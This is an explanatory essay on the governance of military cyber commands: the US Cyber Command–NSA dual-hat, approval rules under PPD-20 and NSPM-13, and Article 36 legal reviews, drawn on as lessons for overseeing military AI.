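# Cyber Commands and the Governance of Military AI

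## Offensive cyber units and the questions they raise for military AI

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt, damage or manipulate a target, rather than only to spy on it. It may erase a server, lock an armed group out of its own accounts or switch off part of a power grid. Governments give this work to specialist units, and many of the military ones are called cyber commands. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, counted more than 40 states that had publicly set one up and at least a dozen more that planned to. Far fewer use them regularly. *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), a review of Smeets's book of the same name, gives his examples of states that actively conduct operations: the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

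Each state that founded an offensive cyber unit had to decide whether intelligence chiefs, military commanders or ministers would control it. Governments now face much the same decision over military AI. The term covers software, from targeting aids to general-purpose models, that a state builds, buys or adapts for its armed forces or intelligence services. Cyber units came first and have existed long enough for governments to learn from their record.

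### From a flaw to an effect

A cyberattack needs a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, the code that does the damage. The US National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* compares this to breaking into a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is an easily picked lock, the access is a route to the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the intruder does with the papers. A cabinet on the International Space Station may have the same poor lock as one in a Washington office, but hardly anyone can reach it.

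Work on a target usually starts with a search for a flaw. Smeets thinks the importance of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, is overrated, though public debate dwells on them. He cites Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking division at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, who said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Known flaws stay open for a long time. Makers of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to issue a fix, and their customers may then be slow to install it. When the Russian state-backed group Sandworm cut power in Ukraine in December 2016, it relied on a known flaw in a substation's protective relays.

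Next the unit needs access to the target's systems. A deceptive email may be enough if the target uses the internet, but a machine with no outside connection requires someone on site. A Dutch mole who posed as a mechanic helped carry out the Stuxnet attack, in which malware sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

Once inside, the intruders stay hidden while they map the network, create extra entrances in case they lose the first, and set up servers that carry commands in and stolen data out. This can take a long time. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked its way deeper into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011.

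The effect is the last stage of a cyber operation. The attacker often cares less about the computer itself than about the machinery it controls or the people who trust its data. Results are hard to predict because small configuration details can change them, and self-spreading malware is hard to recall.

Operation Glowing Symphony was the American campaign in 2016 against the online media of the Islamic State (ISIL). According to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, a Marine reservist working in the NSA's basement noticed that the group distributed its material through only ten core accounts and servers. NPR reporter Dina Temple-Raston, who interviewed nearly a dozen participants, found that the military team got in with phishing emails and planted back doors. The team then prepared for months before receiving the order to strike in November.

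Smeets sorts what a cyber unit needs into five categories: people, exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. He puts people first, and counts not only hackers but also linguists, country specialists, lawyers, and "targeteers" who nominate targets and estimate collateral damage. Infrastructure includes the servers and web domains that a unit abandons after a failed operation, databases of possible targets, and a cyber range, which is a simulated network for training and testing. An established signals intelligence agency has most of these resources while a newly founded military command has few, which largely explains why states argue over where the unit belongs.

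### The gain-or-loss trade-off

Spies and attackers enter a network by the same route, and a National Academies committee found that their operations differ technically only in the payload. The committee's *An Intelligence Community Perspective on Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* adds that access good enough to copy a file could almost as easily be used to rewrite it. The committee imagines an intelligence service that plants programs on a foreign company's network to copy the details of a contract bid, then uses the same programs to alter the bid as the deadline nears. A victim who discovers an intruder cannot easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage, and may assume the latter.

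Secrecy matters more to spies than to attackers, because spies want to stay in a network unnoticed for as long as possible. An attack tends to draw attention. The victim looks for the cause, then finds and closes the entry point and any others like it, which cuts off the intelligence that came through it. Someone therefore has to weigh the gain from the attack against the loss of the source.

In 2008, US officials disagreed over whether to shut down a fake jihadist website that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to uncover terrorist plots in the kingdom. By early that year, senior US military officials had become convinced that extremists were using it to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, according to Nextgov's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010), which carried the opening of a Washington Post report. Gizmodo's *The Department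 of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board* says the site was still giving both governments a great deal of intelligence when the NSA shut it down. The Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated* lists the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the CIA and the NSA as the bodies that took part in authorising the operation. All these accounts rest on one newspaper's reporting, so the details call for some caution. The disagreement is easy to understand, since the officers who ran the site were losing a working source and the commanders were trying to protect soldiers.

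By 2016, weighing intelligence gains against losses had become routine. Planning slides for Glowing Symphony that Vice obtained include an "Intelligence Gain/Loss" assessment, which covers the chance that the target would detect the hackers, and a note that lawyers had no objection. The National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records, also found political and "blowback" assessments, rehearsals and reporting requirements in the papers. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA all helped coordinate the operation. The military disliked the process, and one briefing described the vetting of targets as too "lengthy and difficult". Intelligence officers worried instead about losing intelligence, and a commentary in The Cipher Brief raised the question of how much the campaign had lost.

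Nobody outside government can settle who was right. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, points to research showing that English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped markedly in November 2016 and did not recover as it had after earlier dips. He treats this only as an intriguing correlation. The public can see part of the gain, but any loss of intelligence remains secret.

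### Where a state can put the unit

Norway has placed its offensive cyber capability entirely within its foreign intelligence service, which serves both civilian and military needs, and has no separate cyber command. The defence ministry argued in 2018 that a second organisation would duplicate skills, blur the line between operations inside and outside military campaigns, and cost too much. Under this arrangement, one chief decides whether an attack is worth the intelligence it would lose. Any dispute over whether to spy or attack also stays inside the service, where a parliament or court is less likely to notice it.

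The Netherlands set up a Defence Cyber Command within its armed forces in 2014, for use in armed conflict, and left spying to its intelligence services. Outside war, the command has little power to gather intelligence or scout networks, but it needs that preparation to choose and reach targets. It therefore depends on the military intelligence service and on a signals and cyber unit that the two Dutch intelligence services share. Both work under a different statute from the command and have different habits.

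France separates cyber defence from offence. A civilian agency, ANSSI, defends government networks and is independent of the organisations that carry out attacks. The armed forces have had their own cyber command, COMCYBER, under the chief of staff since 2017, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, appears to run a significant share of French offensive operations outside the military's published cyber strategy. In practice the separation is less strict than it looks. ANSSI may enter the systems from which an attack on France originates in order to neutralise it, which can amount to an offensive operation, and French officials have been building bodies to coordinate defence and offence.

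Some states combine intelligence and military cyber work. Britain's National Cyber Force draws on both GCHQ and the armed forces, and in the United States a single officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA.

Closer integration between intelligence services and military cyber units lets operators hand over targets faster, learn from one another and avoid duplicate work. However, an intelligence service that can also attack may find more and more reasons to do so, and foreign governments that discover its spying tools have better grounds to fear sabotage. When units share tools, the exposure of one operation can also compromise several others. Even so, Norway, the Netherlands and France, despite their differences, all assume that military cyber power depends on the skills, information and infrastructure of intelligence services. Reorganising the units does not remove that dependence, and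 control depends on who decides when intelligence and military interests conflict.

### Three questions for every case

States differ in who may authorise an operation. Some require prior authorisation, in which a senior figure approves each operation or class of operations before it goes ahead. Others rely on delegation, in which a president or minister lets someone lower down approve a class of actions. The existence of a unit does not mean that its operations have been authorised. The orders that formed the task force for Glowing Symphony date from May 2016, but the authorisation to carry out the operation came only on 8 November.

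Political leaders are tempted to delegate authority over cyber operations because cyber conflict has no clear beginning or end. Healey (2022), who helped create what he describes as the world's first cyber command in 1998, makes this point in *Soldiers, Statesmen and Cyber Crises*. In a conventional war, politicians decide when to fight and then give commanders some freedom over how, but online operations against rival states go on all the time, so there is no such handover point. Healey wants any broad authority for offensive campaigns to expire after one or two years, with a "political throttle" that lets the president scale back operations in a crisis. He also argues that civilian control must cover intelligence officers as well as soldiers.

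A legal review is a lawyer's formal judgement on whether a weapon, tool or operation is lawful. Smeets notes that lawyers in cyber units need many conversations with operators before they understand a plan well enough to approve it. They must also know which body of law applies, which is harder when spying and attack are mixed. Watford, a US Army major, writes that cyber operations erase the distinction between military and intelligence activities on which American oversight depends.

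After-the-fact review means that a body outside the chain of command, such as a review agency or a parliamentary committee, examines past operations. An internal lessons-learned exercise is no substitute, because the people who ran the operation also judge it. The public cannot do this review alone either. Its knowledge of how Glowing Symphony was planned comes largely from freedom-of-information requests by journalists and the National Security Archive, and officials blacked out much of what they released.

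Military AI raises the same questions as offensive cyber units because it shares the features that made those units hard to govern. It is secret and technical, and armed forces want it for its speed. It has both intelligence and combat uses, since software that sifts intelligence can also propose targets. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, distinguishes systems that support human decisions from systems that make and carry out decisions themselves. Autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, are of the second kind. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) objects that users of these weapons cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike. The comparison with cyber has limits, partly because engineers generally tailor a cyber tool to one target,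 whereas an army can issue the same AI system to many units.

### Article 36 and software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some governments wanted an international body to judge new weapons during the drafting of the treaty, but the idea lacked support, so each state reviews its own.

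The treaty prescribes no procedure. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* says that a state needs at least a permanent procedure that is mandatory for all arms development and procurement. Some states assign the review to a committee, others to a defence ministry department or a senior military lawyer. The reviewer may reject a weapon or attach conditions to its use. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in rough conditions. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

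More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires. The United States and Israel, which have not joined, review weapons without accepting that Article 36 binds them. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders cannot tell how rigorous the reviews are.

Cyber tools exposed two further weaknesses in weapons reviews before AI did. First, Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that the reviews do not include tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict, which leaves out much of what cyber units do. Second, operators often modify a cyber tool for each target, sometimes during hostilities, but a review covers only the version examined. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert statement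 of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for a new review after significant changes but not minor ones. On Buchan's reading, software that defends a state's own network needs a new review if engineers alter it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone does not need one if it is made lighter and more fuel-efficient.

That test works well enough when a person makes the change. Some AI systems learn only during development, so a review of them goes out of date no faster than a review of other software. A system that keeps learning in service can drift without anyone deciding to modify it, and someone has to notice the drift before asking whether it is significant. Australia addresses this by extending legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this and that only a material change calls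 for a new review. Even on his view, a state would have to keep testing a system that learns in service to know whether a material change had happened.

There is also a dispute about who should do the repeat reviews. Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing from cyber practice, where review by the military lawyer advising the commander on a particular operation may suffice. Buchan doubts this will work for complex AI. Developers cannot always explain such a system's behavior, so good test results may be due more to luck than to design. A commander in the field, even with a lawyer, may lack the technical knowledge to judge those results and have no practical way to consult the engineers.

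## The United States: one officer leads Cyber Command and the NSA

One four-star officer commands US Cyber Command and directs the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual-hat. US officers often hold two posts. The head of US European Command, for example, also commands NATO's military operations. The cyber post is unusual because it joins a fighting command to a national intelligence agency. The Obama administration and both Trump administrations considered separating the two jobs, but one officer still holds both.

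### A temporary arrangement that stayed

The NSA's director also led military network forces before Cyber Command existed. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld divided the military's network task force into a defensive and an offensive part in 2004. Both answered to Strategic Command, which also ran US nuclear forces. That summer Rumsfeld let Strategic Command delegate much of its new information operations mission to the NSA's director, General Michael Hayden. *New Staff Supports Network Attack* (2004), an internal NSA notice, described the role as "another hat". *U.S. Strategic Command Transforming, Decentralizing*, an article from the military news service DVIDS, names Hayden as commander of the network warfare component, the offensive part.

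Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009 and recommended that the president put the NSA's director in charge. The command started on 21 May 2010 under General Keith Alexander, who already ran the NSA. It was at first a sub-unified command, a joint headquarters that reports to a larger one, and it reported to Strategic Command. Officials later gave the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, two reasons for appointing one person to both jobs. According to GAO's *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), they said that Cyber Command could start work sooner with the NSA's tools and infrastructure, and that the military wanted a single chain of command in cyberspace.

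Some people immediately objected to having one officer lead both organizations. Edward Timperlake, a former Pentagon technology official, told The Washington Times (2009) that intelligence agencies had an important role "but should not be in command of all things cyber". Officials expected the arrangement to be temporary, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump's cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he'll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026).

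The White House had a chance to end this arrangement in 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance programmes and as Alexander was preparing to retire. President Obama's review panel recommended separate leaders. In December the White House decided to keep a single leader, arguing that this served both missions best, and Admiral Michael Rogers took over both posts in 2014.

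By the end of 2016 the president had changed position. Obama (2016), in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017*, argued that Cyber Command had outgrown the arrangement and called for a phased separation. The act that Obama was signing made separation harder, however. Section 923 required the president to turn Cyber Command into a full combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct forces from all the services for a region or function. Section 1642 barred the defense secretary from ending the dual-hat until the secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly certified that a split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. The Pentagon also had to determine that:

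- Cyber Command and the NSA each had enough infrastructure for their own cyber missions
- the military had robust systems for planning, coordinating and carrying out cyber operations
- its cyber tools and weapons could achieve the effects it needed
- it could collect intelligence and prepare networks for operations
- it could train people, test tools and rehearse missions
- the Cyber Mission Force, the command's operational teams, was fully operational.

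Obama objected that Congress should leave such decisions to the executive and that the conditions were needlessly bureaucratic. Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA elevates Cyber Command* (2016) reports that Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, opposed a split for the time being. House committees had separately told the Pentagon to assess the arrangement by 1 November 2016, but it never did. Officials told GAO that the new act had made the assessment unnecessary, but GAO pointed out that the act had not cancelled the committees' instruction.

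President Trump ordered Cyber Command's elevation to a combatant command in August 2017, and the change took effect in 2018. Cyber Command now ranked alongside Strategic Command but still shared its leader with the NSA. *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that the elevation had revived the debate over splitting the two roles and that many people thought a split inevitable.

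### Powers over money, buying and training

Combatant commands usually fight with forces that the military services recruit, train and equip. Congress has gradually given Cyber Command some of the services' authorities. In 2015 Congress let the command buy cyber equipment and services directly, up to $75 million a year. The 2016 act added a longer list of powers, now in the U.S. Code section *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*. Under that section, the commander develops doctrine, decides which equipment the force needs, trains and certifies joint forces, and monitors the promotion of cyber personnel.

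In December 2021 Congress went further and made the commander responsible for the money used to train, equip, operate and sustain the Cyber Mission Force. The commander took control of spending in January 2022 and of the whole budget process from fiscal year 2024. The services kept responsibility for military pay and facilities support. In 2022 Congress also ordered the creation of a programme office inside the command to manage the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the shared systems that its operators use. The services must hand over their parts of it by December 2027.

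By June 2026 the command controlled nearly $4 billion of the defence budget, according to the current commander's written testimony to the Senate, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). It is using part of its new freedom to adopt AI. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command's request for one project, "AI for Cyber Operations", rose from $5 million for fiscal year 2026 to $138 million for 2027.

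A civilian, the Principal Cyber Advisor to the defense secretary, supervises the command's use of these powers. The U.S. Code gives the advisor control over the command's administration, including its readiness and specialised equipment, but expressly not over its operations. The commander's staff must also include an inspector general, whose main statutory task is to audit purchasing. The statute therefore provides closer supervision of the command's purchasing than of its operations. Other rules determine who approves operations.

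The new powers matter to the dual-hat because Cyber Command will depend on the NSA until it has tools, systems and people of its own. Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the Pentagon was still working to let the command decide when programmes that the services manage may move to their next stage. The command has also lacked skilled people, and in 2022 Congress ordered a plan to correct shortages of staff for gaining access to networks, building tools and analysing how to exploit targets. Rudd reports that the teams now meet readiness standards but that the force is too small for the threats it faces.

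### Failed splits, a firing and a long vacancy

A few political appointees at the Pentagon tried to end the dual-hat arrangement in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Military leaders rebuffed them, according to *New leadership picks for Cyber Command, NSA coming soon* in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Some members of Congress also protested immediately and forcefully.

The Biden administration looked at the question again in 2022, when the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a study. General Timothy Haugh, who later held both posts, told senators the study had found that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". The government kept the arrangement. Also in 2022, Congress began to require an annual briefing on how the two organisations work together. The Congressional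 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) suggests that Congress could consider a further study from outside the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office.

Advisers to Trump's second transition revived the idea of a split in late 2024. In April 2025, Trump fired Haugh and Wendy Noble, the NSA's civilian deputy director. The administration gave no reason, and Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit. In Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split*, experts said Haugh's dismissal would make it easier to separate the two bodies. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the deputy commander of Cyber Command, became acting head of both and within days defended the dual-hat arrangement before the Senate.

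By September 2025 the administration had shelved the plan. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* relies on anonymous sources, who said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials had reached the same conclusion over the preceding months. These officials believed that dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years, and putting the organisations fully back together another three. The administration apparently issued no presidential memo or other White House document, and a White House official said it had made no long-term decision. Hegseth had told senators in June that he reserved the right to review the matter.

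The administration still needed a permanent leader. The Pentagon chose Lieutenant General Richard Angle, but the White House did not nominate him. Hartman then seemed the obvious candidate until Trump passed him over late in 2025. Hartman had failed to impress some senior defence officials, according to two sources for The Record's *Acting US Cyber Command, NSA chief won't be nominated for the job*. Another source thought that officials who still wanted a split might have opposed his nomination, because a permanent leader with experience of both jobs would be harder to remove from either.

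Trump chose Joshua Rudd, an army general with a background in special operations. At his hearing in January 2026, Rudd praised the dual-hat arrangement but promised to keep assessing whether it was the best way to lead the two organisations. He took office on 20 March 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026), almost a year after Haugh's dismissal. By then the NSA had lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump's return to office. In his June testimony Rudd said that holding both posts let him make decisions "at the speed of war".

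In September 2026 Rudd told the NSA's workforce that he would replace its directorates with five mission centres, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that he allowed 30 days to put the changes in place and that the centres should be fully working by January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, gives October as the expected start. The reorganization is meant to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. A current and a former official said that Rudd and his deputy knew the haste would "break things". When Matishak reported the plan, nobody had explained how it would change the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command.

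The NSA last attempted a change on this scale about ten years ago, when it tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations, and many current and former officials regard the result as a failure. General Paul Nakasone, who held both posts from 2018 to 2024, thinks the new plan is probably necessary but cautioned that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

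### The case for one leader

Defenders of the dual-hat most often argue that it lets the two organisations act faster. If Cyber Command and the NSA disagree, their shared leader can settle the matter at once, while two separate leaders might have to take it to the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence or both. Hartman credited the dual-hat with making operations more precise, and senior members of Congress from both parties agree that it helps the organisations move quickly. The mission that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 is consistent with this argument. Cyber Command had to change course quickly to combine cyber effects and intelligence with the work of the US headquarters for Latin America, and Rudd praises how it did so.

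One successful mission cannot show that two leaders who cooperated closely would have been slower. A shared leader also cannot speed up agencies that leader does not run. The dual-hat arrangement had been in place for six years when the military complained about the slow vetting of its 2016 campaign against ISIL, and much of that vetting involved the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

Most of the evidence about speed also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Haugh and Nakasone, who publicly described the 2022 study's findings, each held both posts. Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* stresses that the 2017 audit similarly conveys only the Defense Department's view of the advantages and disadvantages. The auditors sent questionnaires to 25 parts of the department, and 14 gave complete answers about the dual-hat.

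The second benefit defenders cite is shared talent and equipment. The two organisations use some of the same buildings, networks and training, so Cyber Command did not have to build everything at the start. Access to the NSA's experts also helped it to operate, but after more than a decade the command still had too few people of its own in the most technical jobs. Some people in the intelligence agencies think that Cyber Command hoards NSA resources, and officials told GAO that staff could not always understand how the two bodies divided money and people.

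Defenders also value having one person weigh the gain from an attack against the intelligence it would lose. A leader responsible for both missions has a reason to take both seriously, whereas separate leaders might each argue only for their own. But the arrangement covers only the NSA's sources. In the 2008 dispute over the fake jihadist website, the NSA's director already led the military's network warfare component, but the threatened source belonged to the CIA and the Saudi government, so no one officer was responsible for both sides.

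The dual-hat arrangement also changes who settles disputes between Cyber Command and the NSA. If the two had separate leaders who could not agree, the question would go to the defense secretary or the Director of National Intelligence, civilians who answer to the president and testify to Congress. A shared leader can decide without telling either of them that there was a conflict. Officials told the auditors this was an advantage because it saves time, but it also removes an occasion for civilians to choose between spying and attacking.

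### The case for two

Critics say the dual-hat creates a conflict of interest, though its defenders say it provides balance. Staff at both organisations, including a senior official, told GAO that it increased tension between the two because military and intelligence goals are not always compatible in the same mission. According to Axios, some critics think Cyber Command attacks too little because its leader does not want to expose the NSA's secret access. Other military commands worried instead that Cyber Command would be favoured, with its requests to the NSA taking priority over theirs.

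Outsiders cannot tell whether most decisions favour military or intelligence needs, but the 2026 reorganisation is one of the few visible clues. A general from special operations is reshaping the NSA to serve forces in the field more quickly, which suggests that military needs are gaining priority. However, much of the agency still has a broader mission, including through its new centres for China and global intelligence, and a separate NSA director might have made similar changes under the same administration.

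Others argue that the post is too large for one person. Officials warned in 2017 that the work could become overwhelming as Cyber Command matured and ran more operations. Demand has grown, and Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that the military received far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could fulfil (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The NSA's deputy director eases the burden by handling much of the daily work, but that post was unstable too. The administration named Joseph Francescon to it in August 2025, and he had still not officially started when Trump passed over Hartman. Tim Kosiba held the job by September 2026.

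Critics also fear the power that the post gives to one officer, though they have not produced a public case of a leader abusing the two sets of powers together. Because the two organisations share a leader, one dismissal leaves both without a confirmed chief. This happened in 2025, when Trump dismissed Haugh, who led the country's largest spy agency and its military cyber forces. One acting officer then ran both for nearly a year. With separate leaders, a president could still fire both, but dismissing one would not remove the other.

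The last objection is that open military operations may expose secret intelligence tools. GAO found that the dual-hat had made Cyber Command highly dependent on the NSA's tools and infrastructure, which raised the chance of exposure. The danger was prominent in 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked an NSA vulnerability. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GAO* (2017), that vulnerability enabled WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world, and the destructive NotPetya attack that followed. No public evidence links the leak to a Cyber Command operation, so the episode shows how much damage an exposed tool can do, but not that sharing tools caused the exposure. Appointing a second leader would not remove the risk by itself, because Cyber Command would also have to stop relying on the NSA's tools.

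### Why the two are hard to separate

Cyber Command's reliance on the NSA has been an obstacle to every attempt to split the leadership. Section 1642 made that reliance a legal barrier by requiring the Pentagon to certify that a split would not seriously harm Cyber Command's effectiveness. The more the command relies on the NSA, the harder that is to show. The certification does not cover the dual-hat's effects on the NSA's intelligence work or on civilian oversight, so an administration could find that the arrangement harms both and still be unable to end it.

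A shared leader also gives the two organisations less reason to prepare for separation. The auditors found in 2017 that the two relied on internal processes they would have to formalise under separate chiefs. Officials had drafted an agreement to formalise them, but nobody had approved it. Congress did not give the commander control over the Cyber Mission Force's budget until more than a decade after Cyber Command's founding, so for most of that time the command had limited means to replace what it borrowed from the NSA.

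If the 2025 estimate is right, a full separation could take six years, longer than a presidential term. The administration that began it would bear the disruption and leave the benefits to a successor, who could reverse it. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, expects that a split would be reversed, though probably only after an intelligence failure. The political appointees of 2020 tried to change the leadership while Cyber Command still depended on the NSA. The conditions that Congress set imply the opposite order, in which Cyber Command acquires its own tools, people and written agreements before it gets its own chief. The Pentagon could have planned for that in 2010, when Cyber Command was small, but it treated the shared leadership as temporary without setting an end date.

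## The United States: who approves a cyber operation and who is told

The officer who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA can settle disputes between them, but the president and Congress set the rules on when either may attack a foreign network. Under the 2012 rules, disagreements between agencies went to the White House. Since 2018 the defense secretary has had much more authority to decide, and Congress often learns of an operation only after it is over.

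### The 2012 directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012 and kept it top secret. EPIC (2013), an American privacy group, immediately requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but the NSA refused and the White House released only a summary. The full text became public in June 2013, after Snowden leaked it.

The directive, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, dealt mainly with operations that produce a "cyber effect" outside US government networks, meaning that they manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers, data or the machinery that computers control. It left most existing rules for spying unchanged. Offensive, defensive and spying operations all needed the president's specific approval if they were reasonably likely to have "significant consequences": deaths, serious retaliation, major damage to property, or serious harm to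 foreign policy or the American economy. The head of the agency that wanted to run the operation decided whether it met that test.

Only the president could approve an operation with effects inside the United States, except in an emergency. For an operation with effects abroad, the government needed consent from the country where it expected the effects and from any country hosting the American computers used. It did not need consent for military action the president had approved, for self-defence, or when the president decided, on senior officials' advice, that the need was great enough.

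Agencies had to coordinate their plans before acting. They took unresolved policy questions to a working group run by the White House's national security staff, then to the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, and finally to the Principals Committee of cabinet members. These officials had to weigh the intelligence an attack might gain or lose, the risk of retaliation, the stability of the internet and the example the United States would set for other governments. In an emergency, the defense secretary could order a limited, non-lethal defensive action without waiting for the president, but had to report it as soon as feasible. Agencies also reported to the president each year on how they had used cyber operations and how well these had worked.

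No agency held a formal veto. An objection could still hold up an operation for as long as senior officials took to resolve it.

### Glowing Symphony and the agencies that objected

Operation Glowing Symphony, the 2016 campaign against ISIL's online media, is the best-documented case of this process. Cyber Command received orders in March 2015 to support the war against ISIL, but Martelle describes its April 2016 briefing as still only a very general concept. By 12 September, planners had a detailed plan with objectives and measures of success.

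U.S. Cyber Command then circulated the plan to other agencies and explained it by video to officials from the State Department and the defense secretary's policy office, according to its *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a heavily redacted report on the operation's first month. A targeting board confirmed that ISIL was a valid military target, and the command then sent its papers to the Justice Department. Each offensive mission needed its own plan, risk assessments and legal review. Under a 2007 agreement between the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, the command also had to "deconflict" its targets by checking that the attack would not disrupt another agency's work on the same networks.

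Several agencies refused to agree, but the declassified version does not show which ones or what worried them most. Martelle, citing a Washington Post report, suggests one likely problem was that some of ISIL's material and infrastructure was in other countries, including US allies. An operation against a server in an allied country raises the question of that country's consent, which the 2012 directive had made a matter of presidential policy.

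Admiral Rogers tried to settle the objections with the other agencies' leaders but could not resolve them all. The command then used for the first time a procedure for taking such disputes to the defense secretary. The Deputies and Principals Committees met several times, and officials changed the plan. The defense secretary approved the revised version, and the order authorising the operation went out on 8 November. The order set an initial window of 30 days, but the campaign was still running in July 2017.

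Eight weeks had passed between the detailed plan and the order. The redactions hide how much of that time the dispute took up, but the delay hurt the military plan. The command had meant to coordinate the operation with the offensive to retake Mosul, the Iraqi city that ISIL held, which began in mid-October. In the main text of its assessment, the command concluded that officials had resolved the objections in a way that respected other agencies' interests and preserved the timing the operation needed. But according to a partly redacted sentence in an appendix, the time spent on negotiation prevented the command from doing something as originally designed.

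Ash Carter, the defense secretary who had to handle the dispute, blamed the intelligence agencies. In a 2017 report on the ISIL campaign for Harvard's Belfer Center, he wrote that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because it might hinder their intelligence collection. He would have found this understandable if they had been supplying a steady stream of useful intelligence, but he said they were not. Carter was also "largely disappointed" in Cyber Command, which he thought had never produced really effective cyber weapons against ISIL.

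The declassified papers confirm that agencies objected and senior officials needed time to overrule or satisfy them. The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal* also reports that intervention by Obama's National Security Council caused delay. But the papers do not show whether the objections were sound. The agencies' estimates of what they would lose remain secret, and Carter was a party to the dispute.

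Cyber Command caused some of the trouble itself. Briefing slides dated 22 November 2016, obtained by the National Security Archive, describe the command's deconfliction procedures as too immature for the job. They also record that on the first day, participants kept using an old mission checklist after the operations centre had updated it. According to CyberScoop, ISIL came close to discovering the operation at least once. The procedures improved during the campaign, but Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports that an assessment after 120 days still criticised them.

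Cyber Command's 30-day assessment recommended faster procedures for settling objections. It also advised officials to write those procedures down and test them in further operations before they considered delegating more authority.

### The 2018 memorandum

President Trump replaced Obama's directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The memorandum is classified, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials' remarks and press reports. In March 2020, the Pentagon's general counsel said it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military cyber operations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The secretary can then delegate authority to the head of Cyber Command. The Washington Post reported in September 2018 that the memorandum freed the military from the long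 approval process for actions that would not amount to a use of force or cause death, destruction or significant economic harm.

Under the 2012 process, a department that objected to an attack could send the question up to cabinet level before the attack began. Now that approval is delegated, the defense secretary has permission to act within the limits of any class of operations the president has approved, and other agencies have less opportunity to stop a particular mission. Agencies still coordinate, but one that objects has to persuade someone to intervene. The president's limits, which are secret, therefore matter more than they did when officials argued over each operation.

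### Covert action and the change in the law

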